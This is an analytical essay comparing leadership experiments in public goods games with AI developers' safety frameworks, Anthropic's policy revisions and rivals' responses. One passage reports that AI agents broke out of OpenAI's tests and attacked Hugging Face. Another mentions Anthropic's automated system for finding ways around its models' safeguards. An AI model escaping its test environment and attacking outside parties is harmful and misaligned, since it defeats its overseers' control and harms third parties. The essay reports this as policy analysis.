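In *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information*, Cartwright, Chai and Xue found that contributions were highest when the leader was prosocial, and that telling people how prosocial they themselves were made no difference. They treat the second result as evidence against the idea that people follow a norm they have internalised.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, ran an experiment with AI language-model agents as followers, then repeated it with 120 people. Each group had four players with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Followers saw the leader give 2, 5 or 8 tokens and knew whether the leader had chosen that amount or been forced to give it. The experimenters fixed the amounts, so the leader could not adapt to the followers.

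Both people and agents gave more when the leader gave more, with an estimated effect of 0.491 for people and 0.794 for agents. These appear to be standardised coefficients, which also depend on how much followers differ from one another, so they cannot be compared with the slope of 0.7. The agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, which could by itself make the leader's effect look stronger for agents.

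Both also gave more after a leader's forced contribution than after a voluntary one of the same size. Wang and colleagues suggest that followers blame a leader who chooses to give less than she could, but not one who had no choice. That does not easily explain why the gap among people was wider when the leader gave 5 or 8 tokens than when she gave 2. The result does agree with Arbak and Villeval's finding that followers do not reward a leader for volunteering, and this experiment avoids the selection problem in theirs. However, it had no groups without a leader, so it cannot show whether the example raised contributions overall.

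Other recent work with language models does not isolate the effect of going first. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and Guzman Piedrahita, 2026) reports that elected leaders raised welfare scores by 55.4 per cent in groups of agents that shared a common resource. Those leaders won elections by proposing agendas and did not lead by contributing first. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played with a computer program that always gave everything, matched the group's previous average or gave nothing. The players saw only aggregate feedback, so even the most generous program could not set a visible example.

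## Anthropic's "race to the top" as a test outside the laboratory

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI models while warning that such models could cause catastrophes. It argues that a careful developer can make its competitors more careful too. Anthropic (2026) defines a race to the top as a situation in which "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". The company hoped that its safety policy would lead rivals to write similar ones, which would become voluntary standards and eventually influence laws.

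In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how he encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Many recruits join because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to get hired by Anthropic.

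A company that copies a practice to avoid losing recruits is acting in its own interest and, unlike the conditional cooperators in public goods games, need not want to reciprocate. Suppose a unit of safety effort costs a company 1, returns *m* through a safer world and returns *h* through recruits, customers and reputation. Even a selfish company makes the effort if *m* + *h* is above 1. That can easily be true of a cheap practice that outsiders can see, but is much less likely for a pause that puts the company months behind.

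The size of *h* depends on what rivals do. The first company to adopt a practice stands out to recruits. Once every company has adopted it, it no longer gives any of them an advantage in recruiting, but a company that dropped it alone would lose some recruits. If the leader drops it, the others have less to lose by doing the same, so the same mechanism can lower standards.

### How the frameworks spread

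Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the research organisation GovAI, that it was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready, and would otherwise pause development or hold the model back. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

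OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both came within a few months of its own policy, but Google DeepMind's came eight months later. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

Governments also asked for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

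All three early adopters allowed themselves exceptions. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's changed. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but would have to press the US government for regulation.

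Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might adopt some safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

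The conditional cooperation these companies offered was fragile, because under Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses a single careless developer could be enough to release the rest from their commitments. The students in Zurich, by contrast, responded to the others' average contribution, so one free rider in a generous group lowered their giving only a little.

Anthropic widened its exception before either rival wrote a similar one, so the rivals may have copied it along with the framework. But they could also have taken it from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it advised developers to include such an exception.

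### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

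Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as a unilateral commitment, while security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model became a recommendation to the industry.

The company also promised two new kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to proceed. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

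In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic stated when it would still delay a model.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
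| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise to delay when in the lead applies when a developer has the least to lose by delaying. The promise to match safe competitors depends on every competitor making a convincing case for safety. If each of four competitors independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 66 per cent. With 11 competitors it is 31 per cent. If every developer made the same promise, they could all be safe together, but they could just as well all wait for one another, as players do in a weak-link game.

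The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The promise to copy a competitor's better safeguard has no such condition. It commits Anthropic to being a good follower, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same promise.

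Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it stated that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees entitled to completely unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people.

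Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards on its models and judged the system against what hundreds of outside participants had found for rewards. This is some evidence that Anthropic takes its non-binding goals seriously, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones.

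### The argument over the promise to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, denies that it was a reluctant retreat. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal. He wanted to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

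Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy achieved the most when its targets were demanding but possible. It required strong protection against biological misuse, so many departments had to cooperate on classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. People generally understood the next set of safeguards as a promise to protect against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to do that without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

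According to Karnofsky, this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed the line, it would have to stop, which would greatly harm the company and bring little public benefit. Staff therefore had a strong reason to find that no model had crossed it. He does not believe they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure.

He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either, and a company that paused during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm.

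Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an open admission, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

They still think something was lost with the old promise. Breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have been a credible sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would not have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for models above a certain level.

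Their main concern about the race to the top is that rivals will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. Karnofsky replies that a company with little interest in safety would have abandoned an inconvenient promise anyway. He thinks a reasoned revision sends a better message than dropping the promise at the last moment, and he hopes that outsiders will compare companies' Risk Reports and shame the weaker companies into improving. Such comparisons will work only if rivals publish these reports and enough people care about the results.

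Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he never had any confidence in the policy. If rivals and recruits trust Anthropic's next promises less, its example will also influence them less.

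Mowshowitz objects to the strategy as a whole. Anthropic stays near the front of AI development partly so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to build powerful AI faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks getting others to copy them doesn't justify the acceleration. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully, but he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

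### What rivals did next

The best-known move by a rival in the following months was towards more restraint, when OpenAI slowed its development of new models in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. One was a security incident in which AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

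This matters for Karnofsky's argument because he predicted in February that such a policy would not make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's framework may have contributed to its decision, though the Hugging Face incident might have been enough without it. OpenAI was not copying Anthropic, which had not yet announced a pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) points to another source of pressure, Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action.

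On 12 September Amodei published the first part of his essay, calling for slower development. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, and regards the warnings as marketing that protects Anthropic's position. Agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice, so the more useful test is Amodei's promise to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

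OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's response resembles that of many followers in the laboratory, who give more after a generous contribution but do not match it.

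At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

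The table separates practices by roughly how much they cost the company that adopts them.

| Practice | First of the three developers | Response by others | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | 11 other companies by early 2026 | Low |
| A broad right to weaken safeguards if rivals do | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, early 2025 | None; it limits the cost of the framework |
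| Classifiers against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | Some companies | Moderate |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI in part, November 2026 | Moderate |
| Publicly slowing the training of new models | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic disclosed a delay in November 2026 | High |

Other AI companies have most clearly followed Anthropic's example where doing so requires little sacrifice. This fits Amodei's account of recruits and reputation, but it also makes the number of published frameworks a poor measure of how much restraint the strategy has produced.

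### Did the example cause the copying?

In the Erfurt experiment, followers gave nearly as much as their leaders, but groups without a leader gave at least as much as groups with one. So a leader's example does not necessarily raise contributions, even when others appear to follow it. The same comparison is impossible for Anthropic, because nobody can observe an AI industry in which it never published its policy.

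The timing of OpenAI's framework is consistent with copying, but there were two other influences in the same three months. METR was promoting the idea to companies. Before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and its guidance listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. OpenAI announced before the summit that it was writing such a policy.

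Anthropic may still have contributed indirectly. Its policy gave officials a working example, and the policy's name resembles the heading in their guidance. A government request can explain why a company published something, but not why it chose capability thresholds with matching safeguards. That shared structure probably came from METR, Anthropic or both.

The deadline set in Seoul better explains why later adopters published their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had 17 months to follow Anthropic before February 2025, and all four published just as the deadline arrived. If Anthropic's example had been the main cause, their frameworks should have appeared at more scattered times. The example may have made the Seoul promise easier to ask for, since companies could see that a competitor had already operated under such a policy.

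The later record is even harder to interpret because a company that publishes a framework today may simply be obeying the law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all involve frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Influencing regulation was one of Anthropic's aims, and it counts this as a success. Karnofsky observes that officials find it much easier to require what companies already do. But the laws do not impose the ambitious safeguards or pauses in the original RSP.

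The spread of classifiers also has an alternative explanation. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI activated stronger biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but it already had its own thresholds, and the two companies' models were reaching similar capabilities at about the same time.

Altman's pledge on evaluators is better evidence, because he promised the same specific practice almost immediately. But the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days earlier with a warning about human extinction, and both companies faced pressure from staff and the public. When OpenAI signed its agreements in November, it cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the government had called for similar steps, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example probably influenced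 the pledge, but it is less clear how much it influenced what OpenAI eventually did.

A stronger test would be a burdensome practice that Anthropic adopts alone, when no government requires it and no recent incident makes it urgent. The 14-day waiting period could become such a test. If rivals adopt similar waits after losing recruits to Anthropic over the issue, and say that this is why, it will be hard to attribute the change to anyone but Anthropic.

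### Visibility and private knowledge

Followers in the laboratory see exactly what the leader contributed, whereas AI developers can read one another's policies but cannot easily check what happens inside one another's companies. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's six-week delay because Amodei wrote about it, and they do not know when training would otherwise have begun. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos (Quartz, 2026). Embedded evaluators could help if rivals trusted their reports.

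Developers also know more about their own models than anyone else, like the leader in Nottingham who alone knew what a contribution would return. A costly pause could therefore reveal that a developer knows of a danger its rivals don't. But Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. He presented it as a precaution, so rivals learned something about Anthropic's priorities but had little reason to change their view of the danger.

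Even a convincing warning might not have the effect it had in Nottingham. Followers there copied the leader because they inferred from her contribution that contributing would pay them too. When a rival learns that a certain kind of model is dangerous, it gains from slowing down only if it bears enough of the harm itself or expects others to slow down too. It might also conclude that the model is powerful and hurry to build its own.

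### What a careful developer risks

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed developers' payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and identified five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. These factors correspond closely to the payoffs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma.

| Condition | Meaning for an AI developer | Effect in the game |
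|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects others to be careful too | A higher chance of a cooperative reply |
| Shared upside | All gain more if all are careful | Higher R |
| Low exposure | It loses less if only it is careful | Higher S |
| Low advantage | It gains less by cutting corners while others are careful | Lower T |
| Shared downside | All lose more if nobody is careful | Lower P |

Suppose the outcome is worth 8 to each of two developers if both are careful (R), 4 if both are careless (P) and 1 to a developer who is careful alone (S). By the formula for a first mover in that game, the first developer does better by being careful if the chance of a careful reply is above 43 per cent. Reducing its loss from being careful alone, so that S is 3, lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. If S stays at 1 but both developers come to see mutual carelessness as worth only 2, the threshold falls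 to 14 per cent.

A company risks less with a short delay than with an open-ended pause. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. With several short delays, a company could see whether others respond before it risks more, whereas the original RSP could have required a pause of unknown length.

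A rival's gain from defecting is probably the hardest condition to change. Anthropic argued in June that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Karnofsky goes further and denies that the current situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a company would rather race than have everyone slow down, no example or promise to reciprocate will persuade it to slow down unless its payoffs or beliefs change.

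### No power to exclude, and limits on agreements

Anthropic cannot shut a careless rival out of the market. In the Jena experiment, the power to exclude group members raised contributions far more than the leader's example alone did, so Anthropic's lack of it may matter a great deal. Recruits and customers can punish a company by going elsewhere, but only if they care about safety and can judge how safe each company is.

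Governments could supply the missing sanction. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei also calls for mandatory testing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued the same month that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Williams and Freund earlier criticised Anthropic for doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. Anthropic has since proposed federal legislation, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it plans a further policy framework on the speed of research.

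Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Altman later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get every leading developer to accept one.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a pact, because it generally treats an agreement between competitors more harshly than similar decisions that each makes alone. Leading by example therefore has a legal advantage. A public offer to slow down if others do is harder to classify legally, although the experiments suggest that such an offer would protect the first mover better than slowing down unconditionally.

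### The total, the weakest developer or the leader's share

The number of followers Anthropic needs depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Some safety work resembles a best-shot game, in which only the largest contribution counts. If one company discovers and publishes a better way to control models, everyone can use it. Anthropic can then do good without getting anyone else to do research, as long as rivals adopt the result.

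Blocking help with biological weapons is closer to a weak-link game. A user refused by one company can try another, so the danger may depend on the least protected model that is capable enough to help. Each additional developer is then another possible point of failure. In the weak-link experiments, players who choose less effort than the others lower their own payoff, but a developer that spends less on safeguards may gain customers or time. Anthropic and its competitors therefore also face the temptation to defect found in a prisoner's dilemma.

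Other harms may add up across all use of AI. Suppose each developer's share of the risk is proportional to its share of use, and Anthropic has 40 per cent of use. If it halves the risk from its own models, total risk falls by 20 per cent even if no other developer follows. If the safeguards drive half of its users to unprotected competitors, total risk still falls by 10 per cent. On these assumptions, losing users reduces the benefit of the safeguards but does not raise total risk above its original level.

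Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own therefore holds only if its position near the front brings safety benefits that would disappear if it fell behind, through research, evidence for governments or influence on rivals. A loss of market share is not enough. These benefits must also outweigh both the direct benefit of pausing and the extra speed that Anthropic adds to the race. Karnofsky and Amodei think they do, but Mowshowitz doubts it. They disagree largely about how much rivals follow Anthropic, which the record since 2023 leaves uncertain for the most demanding practices.
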